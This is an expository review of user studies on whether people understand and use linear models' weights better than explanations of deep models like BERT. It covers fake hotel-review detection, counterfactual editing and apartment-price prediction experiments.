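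### A test on AI practitioners

Dervovic and colleagues sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their firm, JP Morgan, to find out whether people read the straight version better. Of the 46 who responded, 36 completed the training examples and answered enough questions to be included. Each of six test scenarios showed two small models, one logistic and one its straight version, each with a constant and two weights. Participants saw an input and each model's output for it. Then one of the two features changed, and they had to say whether each output would go up or down and by roughly how much, choosing from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know".

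Participants were only slightly better at predicting the direction with the straight models (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, 3 to 16 percentage points), as expected, because the sign of the weight gives the direction in both models. For predicting the amount, the interval was 23 to 50 points. Most answers about the amount were right with the straight models, but with the logistic ones the most common answer was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and few were correct. Even so, participants hardly noticed the difference. When asked which model was easier to use, they most often answered "neither", while 13 chose the straight one and one chose the logistic one.

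The paper concludes that skilled people can't reliably reproduce what a small logistic model does from its weights, but its design supports a weaker claim. Nobody told the participants that one of the models was logistic, so they had to guess the formula from three training examples as well as apply it. People who knew the formula and had a calculator would surely have done better. The study is still a useful warning, because many real users of a risk score would also get the weights without the formula, and few of them would work in AI.

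### How people do the sum

Participants in many experiments only have to judge whether the score is above or below zero, not work out an exact probability. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people make this judgment with a list of weights and with a decision tree, which leads them through a series of yes-or-no thresholds to an answer.

In a first study, 24 students thought aloud while predicting the output of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms by six features. To explain the network, they were shown weights or decision trees from simpler models that imitated it. Some students with weights estimated the result by multiplying the larger items, ignoring the small ones and comparing rough totals. When the total was near zero, one of them said "the exact math involved is too complicated for me." Others avoided multiplying and went by impressions,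 for instance that a wide mushroom is probably Type 1. Students with a tree simply followed the branches.

The researchers then built a computer simulation of a person who uses these strategies. The simulated person stores weights and thresholds in memory and recalls them more easily after frequent or recent use. For approximate calculation, the strength of the evidence is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of its parts. If three features contribute +3, +1 and −1, the strength is 3/5, or 0.6, and the choice is fairly easy. If they contribute +3, −2 and −0.9, it is 0.1/5.9, or about 0.02, and the simulated person is nearly guessing. A controller trained by trial and error picks a strategy for each case, based on both the chance of being right and the time the strategy takes.

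In the main experiment, 340 people recruited online each made 40 predictions of the network's output, with feedback after each one. They then tried to flip the output in 40 more cases by changing a single feature. Different groups saw weights, trees or a mixture, and the explanation appeared in only some trials.

Whether people did better with trees or weights depended on the data. On the mushroom data, with the explanation on screen, they predicted 78.7 per cent of outputs correctly with trees and 65.6 per cent with weights. Rawshan and colleagues attribute this partly to the mushroom data being less linear. On the wine data, with the explanation hidden, people who had learned from weights got 72.3 per cent right, against 63.9 per cent for trees. People also did better with weights when they had to flip the wine prediction, but still succeeded only 43.6 per cent of the time, against 26.8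 per cent with trees.

One result complicates the case for showing weights. People with trees did much better when the tree was on screen than when it was hidden, but people with weights did about equally well either way. The researchers take this to mean that weights are easy to remember. It could also mean that many people ignored the weights and learned from the feedback. The wine result suggests that the weights taught people something, but no group got feedback without an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the two interpretations.

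The simulation suggests a reason for the difference between strategies. On the wine data, simulated people were right 48 per cent of the time when they calculated approximately, which is no better than guessing, and 73 per cent of the time when they went on impressions. On the mushroom data, calculation did better, with 63 per cent right against 53 per cent. The wine features have larger values, which makes mental sums harder. If that is the reason, changing the units could have made the same model easier to use. However, these percentages come from a simulation fitted to the same participants whose results it reproduces.

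The weights were also only an approximation of a neural network. The researchers chose cases in which the approximation agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time, so someone who calculated perfectly from the weights would still have mispredicted the network's output in one case out of ten, which can't happen when the model itself is linear.

### Features people don't recognise

Someone who can compute a linear model's weighted sum may still not know what its features are. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire to measure this and had 1,440 people use it to rate features from hiring, medicine and lending. The first part covers whether people know what a feature measures and can understand its units, and the second covers whether the feature seems relevant to the outcome and fair to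 use. For numerical features, the two parts correlated only moderately, at about 0.5, so people may know what a feature is without seeing why it should count.

In a small follow-up reported in *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 54 people for two datasets, one of which predicts whether someone smokes from medical measurements. In that dataset, age was the easiest feature to understand and hearing in the left ear was the hardest. The researchers suspect that people understood the idea of hearing but not the scale used to record it. In one of the explanations they generated, a person is probably a smoker partly because of a "gtp" of 127, which is above average.

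GTP is a liver enzyme. With an invented weight of +0.01 per unit, a reading of 127 adds 1.27 to the score. A reader without medical training can see exactly how much the feature counted and in which direction, but can't judge whether it should have. A doctor would know that heavy drinking also raises the enzyme and might discount the reading for a patient who drinks. This kind of knowledge lets people catch a model's mistakes, and they can't get it from a weight.

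A model can use clearer features without losing much accuracy. Rossberg and colleagues took the ten most useful features for each model and kept the five that people rated as clearest. Compared with models that used the five most useful features, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, and in one of the four comparisons it rose slightly. Both papers reasonably assume that obscure features make an explanation less useful, but neither tests this by giving the explanations to people who have to make decisions.

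### Lipton's argument

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued that a linear model isn't automatically more transparent than a neural network. Lipton distinguished several meanings of transparency. One is whether a person could hold the whole model in mind and work through a prediction in reasonable time. Another is whether each part of the model, such as a feature and its weight, has a meaning a person can grasp.

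A linear model with thousands of features fails the first test, and a compact neural network might do better. Suppose ten highlighted words in a review add up to +0.9, and 90 other words have an average weight of −0.02. Nobody would look at any of those 90 words, but together they contribute −1.8, which brings the total to −0.9, so the model calls the review genuine.

Heavily engineered features cause a linear model to fail the second test. Modellers often transform and combine the raw data so that a linear model can capture more complicated patterns. For example, a model might use the number of arrests a, its square, and a feature that equals a for people under 25 and zero for everyone else:

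s = 0.5a − 0.04a² + 0.3 × (a if under 25) + …

This model is still linear in its features, but the effect of an arrest now depends on the person's age and how many arrests came before it. For someone over 25, a second arrest adds 0.38 to the score and a seventh subtracts 0.02. For someone under 25, the same arrests add 0.68 and 0.28. The model therefore loses one of the main attractions of a linear model, which is that an arrest has the same effect in every case. Neural networks, by contrast, often work directly on raw words or pixels, so people at least know what the inputs are.

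Lipton also pointed out that a weight can change sign when the modeller adds or removes other features. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

The argument is convincing as a warning against the word "interpretable", though it rests on definitions rather than tests on people. It also doesn't show that linear models and networks are equally hard to read. A network whose inputs are familiar words still has no fixed weight for any of them. A modeller can also keep a linear model readable by not engineering the features and accepting some loss of accuracy.

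### Few, familiar and standardised features

Defenders of linear models can reply that most of these obstacles come from careless choices. If a model uses a few familiar features on a common scale, the units problem disappears, the sum is short, and the modeller can check every pair of features and drop one from any pair that nearly duplicate each other. The probability curve doesn't matter when people see only the predicted label, because the label changes where the score crosses zero. The hotel-review and recidivism studies meet these conditions to very different degrees.

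| Obstacle | Hotel reviews | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Related features | Likely, since words such as "Michigan" and "Avenue" occur together | Likely, since older defendants have had more years in which to be arrested |
| Suppressors | Possible, and hard to find among thousands of words | Possible, since age may correct the number of arrests |
| Units | Minor if a word simply counts as present or absent | Serious without standardising, since years and arrests differ in scale |
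| Number of features | Thousands, with ten highlighted | Seven, all shown |
| Unfamiliar features | Familiar words with an unfamiliar link to deception | Mostly familiar |

The hotel-review model is partly protected against extreme weights because a maximum-margin SVM keeps the sum of its squared weights small, much as ridge regression does. It therefore tends to split weight between words that occur together. But the highlights can then mislead participants by leaving out words the model relies on. If "Michigan" and "Avenue" each get half the weight that one of them would get alone, both may drop out of the top ten. Participants can easily read the words that do appear, though they may not understand why "Chicago" is among them.

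In a linear model of the recidivism data, age could have a negative weight for two reasons. Younger people tend to reoffend more. Five arrests by the age of 20 are also a worse sign than five by the age of 60, so a negative weight on age helps turn a count of arrests into something like a rate. A participant who sees one colour for age can't tell how much of the weight comes from each reason.

Weights can still be hard to read when a model has few features. The practitioners at JP Morgan struggled with two features. Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between participants given models with three non-zero weights and those given models with six. The examples of opposite signs and suppressors above need only two features each, and a short list can easily contain a related pair, such as bathrooms and floor area in the eight-feature apartment model. A modeller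 can remove a near-duplicate with little loss of accuracy, but removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse. In the case with the double weight, dropping the second sensor would leave a single weight that is easy to read correctly, but would lower the correlation with the right answer from 0.92 to 0.83.

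## Whether people decide better with explanations from a simple model than from a deep one

Liu, Lai and Tan claim that people do better with explanations from a simple model than from a deep one. Their evidence is the third experiment in Lai, Liu and Tan's "Chicago" paper. The result is clear, but several things could have caused it.

### Six groups and three kinds of highlights

The experiment had 480 participants from Mechanical Turk, 80 in each of six groups. Everyone judged 20 hotel reviews, chosen at random from the test set, and saw ten highlighted words in each. The highlights came from the weights of a linear SVM for two groups, from BERT's attention for two, and from LIME applied to BERT for two. Only one group in each pair had training first.

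In training, participants labelled ten example reviews. After labelling each one, they saw the correct answer, the model's prediction and the highlights for at least ten seconds. An algorithm picked the examples so that important words would be repeated. It counted a word only if the word was highlighted in two examples at least three places apart, because people remember things better when repetitions are spaced out. Because the choice of examples depended on the highlights, trained participants in different groups studied different reviews.

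Participants judged the 20 reviews without seeing the model's predictions. BERT is more accurate than the SVM, so showing predictions would have given the BERT groups an advantage unrelated to the highlights.

Before collecting any data, the researchers registered three predictions: people would do better with the SVM than with BERT, better with LIME than with attention, and better with training than without. All three came true. Lai (2022), in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, gives the figures, in per cent:

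| Source of highlights | Accuracy without training | Accuracy with training | Trained people who found the tutorial useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM weights | 64.1 | 72.8 | 85.0 |
| BERT, attention | 54.1 | 58.2 | 47.5 |
| BERT, LIME | 59.2 | 64.9 | 57.5 |

With the trained and untrained groups combined, the differences between the three sources are statistically significant (p < 0.001 for each pair). Training appears to have helped most with the SVM, where accuracy rose by 8.7 points, compared with 5.7 for LIME and 4.1 for attention. But each accuracy is based on 1,600 judgements, so a three-point difference between two gains could easily be due to chance.

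The usefulness ratings also favour the SVM, but participants seem to have given the tutorials some of the credit for help they got later. In the paper's first experiment, where participants saw no highlights after training, only 65 per cent found the same kind of SVM tutorial useful.

### Learning that "Chicago" is deceptive without knowing why

Before the large experiments, Lai, Liu and Tan ran a small study with 16 engineering graduate students, who took a tutorial, thought aloud while judging 20 reviews, and then did an interview. Twelve of them had a tutorial with highlighted examples, and all twelve were puzzled about why particular words counted as deceptive or genuine. They made up reasons to help them remember. Seven of the twelve relied on memorised words to judge new reviews. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive", but said they "can't seem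 to find a rhyme or reason" for it.

The researchers explain "Chicago" as a sign of deception by noting that people who invent a stay tend to name the city, while people who were there tend to name specific places. Some students arrived at similar ideas without help. One called a review deceptive because it "didn't have anything specific to offer", which is close to a guideline in the written tutorial. Another used length as a clue, reasoning that nobody would spend much time writing a review.

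The students worked with tutorials based on the SVM, so the interviews can't show whether BERT's words would have puzzled them more. They do suggest that any advantage the SVM has may not depend on people understanding its reasons. Participants in the best group of the third experiment probably didn't understand them either. To do well, they only had to remember which words were red or look at the colours on the screen.

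### Attention highlights have no sign

BERT's attention values don't show which answer a word favours, so the attention groups saw only shades of blue, while the SVM groups saw red and green. The groups therefore differed in both model and colour scheme.

The paper's second experiment suggests that the colour scheme caused most of the difference. All its highlights came from the SVM, and trained participants got 70.7 per cent right with signed highlights but only 57.8 per cent with unsigned ones. Trained participants shown BERT's attention did about as well as the second group, at 58.2 per cent. The comparison is rough because the groups come from separate experiments with slightly different training, but it suggests that BERT's complexity explains little of the difference. Unsigned highlights seem to be nearly useless on this task whichever model they come from. Without training, people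 with attention highlights did no better than a group in the first experiment that had neither training nor highlights and got 54.6 per cent right.

The comparison with LIME is fairer because LIME's highlights are also red and green. The SVM's lead over LIME is smaller, at 4.9 points without training and 7.9 with it.

### Counting the colours

Signed highlights allow label leakage, which means people can count the colours to work out the model's answer and copy it without learning anything about the case or the model.

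People could partly infer the hidden predictions from the explanations. If they had inferred BERT's answers from LIME's colours as easily as they inferred the SVM's answers from its weights, they would have done slightly better with BERT, because BERT is right more often. They did worse with BERT, so either LIME's colours were a poorer guide to the right answer or people followed them less often.

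A simple calculation shows how either could produce the result. Suppose trained participants go with the majority colour on 60 per cent of reviews, and on the rest they do as well as people without any help, at 54.6 per cent. If the majority colour is right 85 per cent of the time, their accuracy is

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.546 = 0.728

which happens to be the trained SVM group's score. To get the LIME group's 64.9 per cent, keep everything the same but let the majority colour be right only about 72 per cent of the time. Or keep the colours at 85 per cent and let people follow them on only 34 per cent of reviews. The 60 and 85 per cent are invented. Lai, Liu and Tan could have narrowed this down by reporting how often the majority colour matched each model's prediction, but they don't.

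This calculation also assumes that people learn nothing about deception from the highlights, which is too pessimistic. But most of the benefit seems to depend on seeing the highlights while working. In the first experiment, people who had the SVM's example tutorial and then worked without highlights got 57.9 per cent right, about 15 points below the trained SVM group in the third experiment.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring how much an explanation reveals by estimating how well an ideal reader could do with only the explanation, compared with the full text. They applied this method to Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment, which used the same hotel reviews. They estimate that the highlights alone would give such a reader roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the improvement over guessing that the full review would give. Those highlights had no signs,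 and signed ones should reveal more.

In their reanalysis, among people who could see the model's prediction, highlights raised accuracy by about 10 points. Highlights on randomly chosen words raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap. People can't learn the model's patterns from random highlights, so these probably helped by making people more willing to follow a prediction that was usually right. The model's own highlights may have helped partly for the same reason.

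Leakage isn't always a fault. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reader who has the text and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from the same two things. An explanation can help only people who can't extract all the information themselves. If accurate decisions are the only goal, colours that are easy to count may be a very good explanation. But then the SVM's lead over BERT doesn't mean people understood the SVM better.

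### Whether the same words keep coming up

The SVM may also have an advantage because its explanations are consistent. If "Chicago" is red in one review, it is red in every review where it appears among the top ten words. With LIME applied to BERT, it might be red in one review, green in another and missing from the top ten in a third. The SVM's words would therefore be much easier to memorise.

In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) studied how much different models agree on which words are important. They trained models including linear SVMs, boosted decision trees, LSTMs (an older kind of neural network) and BERT on three tasks: the hotel reviews, the sentiment of Yelp reviews, and the sentiment of single sentences. For each text, they listed the most important words according to the model's own internals, LIME and SHAP. They compared lists by Jaccard similarity,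 which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of different words on both. Two lists of ten that share five words have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33.

The lists for the SVM and the decision trees overlapped more with each other than with those for the neural networks, whichever method produced them. The three methods also produced less similar lists for a given neural network than for a simpler model. On the hotel reviews, the lists that different methods produced for BERT overlapped little more than random lists would. The two BERT conditions in the later experiment therefore probably highlighted largely different words, even though they explained the same model.

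The paper prints the lists for one Yelp review, by a regular customer of a burrito restaurant. These are the top ten words in three of them:

| Source | Top ten |
|---|---|
| SVM weights | sauce, seating, park, prepared, even, always, can, fresh, quick, favorite |
| BERT, attention | a full stop, ingredients, relatively, quick, places, enough, dinner, typically, me, i |
| BERT, LIME | one, watch, to, enough, limited, cause, and, fresh, hot, favorite |

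The two BERT lists share only the word "enough", a similarity of 1/19, or about 0.05. LIME's list shares "fresh" and "favorite" with the SVM's weights. One example is weak evidence, but it shows how differently a participant might see the same review depending on the explanation.

LIME didn't fully reproduce the SVM's own weights either. On this review, only five of LIME's top ten words for the SVM are also in the top ten by weight. LIME can recover a linear model exactly only from its score, but Lai, Cai and Tan gave it just the SVM's yes-or-no answers, coded as 0.999 and 0.001, so it had to fit a straight line to a sudden jump. LIME therefore added its own error, and participants who saw its highlights for BERT faced both that error and BERT's more complicated patterns. The 2020 experiment had no group that saw LIME's highlights for the SVM, which would have helped separate the two.

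Lai, Cai and Tan also used entropy to measure how much the important words varied across a whole dataset. If the same ten words filled every top-ten list, the entropy would be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If 1,000 words appeared equally often, it would be about 10 bits. The neural networks had higher entropy than the SVM, meaning that their important words varied more from text to text. Lai, Cai and Tan end by asking whether people would do better when the important words vary less. Lai, Liu and Tan cited the SVM's lower entropy as one reason to expect people to do better with its explanations than with BERT's. Their result is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it, because the SVM and BERT differ in many other ways.

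### Guessing a model's answers and editing reviews to change them

A better test would give people consistent explanations of a deep model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) came close, although its participants had to understand a model rather than spot fake reviews. The study used the same kind of hotel reviews and two models, a logistic regression on single words and BERT.

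Participants first guessed whether the model would call a review genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its answer or, ideally, change the answer. The screen showed the model's new confidence after each edit. Participants had to keep the reviewer's opinion of the hotel intact, so they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a complaint about the staff.

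The study had 173 participants in seven groups of about 25. Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews over about 90 minutes, with one test review after every two training reviews. Highlights appeared only in the training reviews, and only after the participant had guessed the model's answer. The researchers left them out of the test reviews partly because highlights can give away the model's answer, a problem called label leakage. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so on average each saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

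For the logistic regression, one group saw no explanation and another saw highlights based on the model's weights. For BERT, one group saw no explanation, one saw highlights from LIME, and one saw highlights from integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up how the model's output changes as the input moves from a blank starting point to the actual text.

The last two groups saw explanations of BERT that came from a linear model. Arora and colleagues ran BERT on about 13,700 further hotel reviews and trained a linear "student" to imitate its answers. The student's answers matched BERT's 88.2 per cent of the time. Both groups saw highlights based on the student's weights. During the participants' training, one group also saw a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each class, which the researchers call global cues.

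In the results table, confidence is the model's probability for its original answer, so a fall from 95 to 85 per cent counts as 10 points.

| Model and explanation | Model's answer guessed correctly (%) | Answers changed, training (%) | Answers changed, test (%) | Fall in confidence, training (points) | Fall in confidence, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
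| Logistic regression, weights | 54.5 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, student's weights | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's weights and global cues | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly helped people to guess a model's answers. They guessed 54.5 per cent of the logistic regression's answers correctly if they had seen its weights in training and 53.1 per cent if they hadn't, which is hardly better than chance. Without explanations, they guessed BERT's answers at least as well as the logistic regression's, which weakens the case that linear models are easier to understand. Participants made all these guesses before seeing any highlights, so they couldn't count colours as participants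 could in Lai, Liu and Tan's experiment.

The weights were much more useful for editing while they were on screen. In training, people who could see them changed the logistic regression's answer by editing in 36.7 per cent of reviews, against 8.2 per cent for people who couldn't. In the test, where the weights were hidden, the figures were 16.0 per cent for people who had seen them in training and 15.0 per cent for those who hadn't.

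The weights may have had a small lasting effect on confidence. In the test reviews, people who had seen them lowered the model's confidence by 2.9 points more than people who hadn't, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0. This difference is described in the paper's text as significant at the 5 per cent level, but marked in its table as significant only at the 10 per cent level. The table is the better guide, so people may have learned nothing from the weights that they could use later.

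With BERT, LIME didn't help participants even during training, although they did follow it. The first word they replaced was among the top fifth of highlighted words 67 per cent of the time with LIME, compared with 43 per cent with the logistic regression's weights. But editing the words that LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words that the student or integrated gradients highlighted. In this study, at least, LIME misdirected people, which makes it more plausible that its colours were also a poor guide in Lai, Liu and Tan's experiment.

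People did best with explanations from the linear student. When they saw the student's weights and the global word lists, they changed BERT's answer in 31.6 per cent of test reviews, against 12.4 per cent without an explanation. After adjusting for which reviews people saw, the estimated difference was 18.7 points (interval 10.8 to 26.6). The student's weights alone had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance, so the word lists seem to matter a good deal. Even in the test reviews, when the lists were no longer on screen, about one in five edits used a word from them.

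The student helped people more than LIME did, even though it imitates BERT imperfectly and, unlike LIME, is not designed to fit each review closely. This is probably because its words mean the same thing in every review and people can remember them. If so, people may need a simple explanation more than a simple model. A researcher could keep BERT for its accuracy and explain its predictions with a linear imitation, although the imitation would sometimes disagree with BERT and mislead participants about BERT's answer.

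The study is limited evidence about decisions because the groups were small and nobody had to judge whether a review was really fake. Learning that deleting "Chicago" makes BERT less likely to label a review fake may not help someone spot fake reviews. Also, no group had global cues for the logistic regression. With them, people might have changed the linear model's predictions just as easily.

### Teachers and estate agents

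In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) found no general advantage for simple models. They ran two surveys with 168 people each. In one, people who worked in primary and secondary education saw models that predicted whether a Portuguese student would fail the final year of high school. In the other, people who worked in property rental and leasing saw models that predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000.

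Each survey had four systems. One was a linear regression, shown as a formula with a cut-off, and one was a decision tree, shown as a diagram. The other two were black boxes that used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is too large to read. Only one of these two came with SHAP diagrams for the individual case. Each participant used one readable system and one black box, in random order. For each system, they predicted its output for one student or house and named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

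Neither survey found a significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task. Participants rated the readable models significantly more confusing. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded people, and that people can learn what a system does without knowing how it works.

Grouping linear models with trees hides some of the detail. On the question about the most important feature, the linear regression did very well and the tree did worst, because people tended to pick whatever stood at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch. These are the numbers who named the right feature:

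| System | Education survey | Housing survey |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 72 of 77 (94%) | 71 of 84 (85%) |
| Random forest with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) | 75 of 88 (85%) |
| Random forest without SHAP | 60 of 69 (87%) | 45 of 72 (63%) |

On this question, the linear model was as good as a random forest with SHAP and better than one without it. It did less well when people had to predict the model's output. In the housing survey, people given the formula were significantly worse at this than people given the tree, while those given the forest with SHAP were slightly better. People have to work out a sum to use the formula, whereas SHAP shows them the contributions to a single prediction already calculated.

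These results conflict with Lai, Liu and Tan less than they seem to, because they come from a random forest rather than a deep network, and from tables with a handful of familiar features, which are easier to take in than a 150-word review. The black boxes were also less opaque than the name suggests, because everyone saw how important each feature was to the model overall. On the screens for the forest without SHAP, darker rows marked more important features, so people could name the top feature by finding the darkest row. Some participants also misunderstood the question about the top feature overall and named the one that mattered most for the particular student or house. Each person answered each question only once per system, so the surveys could have missed a modest difference between readable models and black boxes.

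Like Arora and colleagues, Bell and colleagues tested understanding rather than decisions, so their participants never had to decide which students needed tutoring. Of the studies described here, only Lai, Liu and Tan's had participants judge what was true with highlights from either a linear model or a deep one.

### Newer evidence on explanations of complex models

If people do worse with a complex model's explanations, it may be because the explanations contain less information about the right answer. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests this by turning explanations into predictors and measuring their AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It compares them with the black box itself and with an interpretable additive model, which resembles a linear model but lets each feature's effect follow a curve.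 The black box reached an AUC of 0.917, the additive model 0.900, and a predictor built from the black box's SHAP explanations 0.895. On those datasets, the explanations contained almost as much information about the task as the additive model did. A person may still be unable to extract that information, and a different method, such as LIME on BERT, could lose much more of it.

Another possibility is that researchers have used the wrong explanations of deep models. The methods that Lai, Liu and Tan used with BERT were designed to describe the model, and nobody had adjusted them to help readers decide. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an attempt to do this. Its participants had to tell human writing from AI writing, a task as hard for them as spotting fake reviews. They got 50.2 per cent right with the text alone, 63.8 per cent with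 explanations from a language model trained on records of how people had decided, and between 51.2 and 55.2 per cent with five other kinds of explanation.

The training data had to come from people, because explanations trained on a language model's decisions raised accuracy only to 55.2 per cent. A language model standing in for a participant scored 76.4 per cent with the untuned explanations, while real people scored close to chance with them. So an explanation can contain enough information for a good decision and still be of little use to people. Training on human decisions might also improve explanations of BERT, in which case the SVM's lead of 5 to 8 points over LIME would be due more to LIME than to deep models.

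## Whether seeing the weights helps people use a model's predictions

Experiments that compare a simple model with a deep one change more than what people see, because the models also differ in accuracy and make different mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept the predictions fixed and changed only how much of the model people could see. They ran four experiments on apartment prices with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk and registered their hypotheses before each one.

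### The same predictions on four screens

Each of the four screens presented a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. The groups with hidden weights are also informative about deep models, because those participants had no reason to think the model was linear.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model had this formula in front of them:

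price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning each one's sale price after estimating it. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. A fifth group worked without a model. Everyone earned a fixed $2.50, regardless of accuracy.

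These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, in thousands of dollars:

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the prediction | Error of own estimate against the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Eight features, weights visible | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Two features, weights hidden | 206 | 144 | 232 |
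| Eight features, weights hidden | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | – | – | 331 |

Showing people the weights of a two-feature model made its predictions much easier to guess, as the researchers had expected. Showing eight weights didn't help, and the people who saw them had the largest errors of the four groups. Even with two weights, many people can't have calculated the full sum, because that would have put every guess within $50,000 of the rounded prediction, and their average error was $132,000.

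The researchers had also expected people to follow the model more closely when shown two features and their weights than when shown eight features without weights. On average, people's estimates differed from the model's prediction by $155,000 with two features and weights and by $151,000 with eight features and no weights, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). The margin of error on that gap is roughly $12,000 either way, so the experiment rules out a large benefit. People would have gained by following the model more closely, because either model alone was off by only about $180,000 on these apartments.

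Seeing the weights may have made people follow the predictions slightly less. With the two- and eight-feature groups combined, the estimates of people who saw the weights were about $12,000 further from the model's prediction than those of people who didn't (p = 0.016). The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and the difference was reversed in a later experiment.

People's stated confidence in the model was a poor indicator of how closely they followed it. Participants who saw the two weights reported more confidence in its predictions than those who saw eight features without weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow the predictions more closely. The second experiment did not find the same difference in confidence.

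That experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were nearly the same. When guessing the model's prediction, people who saw two weights were off by $12,000 on average, and the other groups by $20,000 to $26,000. Participants' own price estimates differed from the model's prediction by about $14,000 in three of the groups and $16,000 in the group that saw eight weights.

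### The $350,000 bathroom

The last two apartments in each test were unusual, and the researchers chose them to make the model go wrong. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

which participants saw as $1.5 million. With a single bathroom the same apartment would come to $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms account for $700,000 of the prediction. Nobody knows what such an apartment would sell for. But the materials for the four experiments include four real one-bedroom apartments of 750 to 925 square feet, and those sold for between $649,000 and $1.17 million.

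The weight of $350,000 per bathroom works well enough for ordinary apartments, where a second bathroom usually comes with more space. Every ordinary two-bathroom apartment participants saw had at least two bedrooms and 1,140 square feet. But a linear model adds the same amount for a bathroom in every apartment, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the overestimate to the fact that the model does not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

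Participants who saw the weights could have spotted the model's mistake by asking whether a third bathroom in a small apartment is really worth $350,000. But they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw no weights, in both the first experiment (p = 0.003) and the second (p < 0.001). This went against the researchers' intuition that seeing the weights would help people correct the mistake. In the first experiment, the four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million.

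The other unusual apartment was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted a price of $1.19 million and the eight-feature model predicted $1.10 million. People did best on this apartment without a model. Among those who had a model, people who saw its weights made larger errors than people who didn't.

Oddly, in the first experiment, participants who saw the weights and those who didn't made guesses about equally far from the model's prediction for this apartment. This is probably because the researchers measured absolute distance. By that measure, a guess $100,000 above a prediction that is already too high deviates as much as a guess $100,000 below it. In the fourth experiment, they used a signed difference, which avoids the problem.

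### Asking for people's own estimates first

The third experiment used a sequential design, so the researchers could measure how far the model's prediction moved each person's estimate. Their measure is called weight of advice. (The "weight" here has nothing to do with a model's weights.) If u₁ is a person's first estimate, m the model's prediction and u₂ the person's final estimate, then

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

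Suppose someone first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.3 million. The weight of advice is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Someone who adopts the prediction scores 1, and someone who ignores it scores 0.

The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, and it can become very large when the two are close. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which uses it for forecasts, leaves out cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast and limits the remaining scores to between 0 and 1. Because the measure uses absolute values, it also ignores whether a person moved toward the prediction or away from it, so someone who moved from $1.0 million down to $0.7 million in the example would also score 0.6.

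The researchers analysed responses from 999 people, who estimated all twelve prices before learning that there was a model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. One extra group saw the eight-feature model's predictions labelled "Human Expert", with the weights hidden. The average weight of advice was 0.64 in both groups with visible weights. With hidden weights, it was 0.55 for the two-feature model, 0.60 for the eight-feature model, and 0.61 when that model was labelled "Human Expert". These averages are higher than those in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, where forecasters gave a weight of 0.41 to a personal AI's advice and 0.44 to a human expert's, though the tasks and the calculations differ.

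The registered comparison was again between a two-feature model with visible weights and an eight-feature model with hidden weights, and 0.64 is not significantly more than 0.60 (p = 0.2). But that comparison changes both the number of features and the visibility of the weights. When the two- and eight-feature groups are combined, people who saw the weights moved further towards the model (0.64) than people who didn't (about 0.58, p = 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report this result in an appendix and don't discuss it. The third experiment therefore gives modest evidence that visible weights make people follow a model more, while the first gives slight evidence against it.

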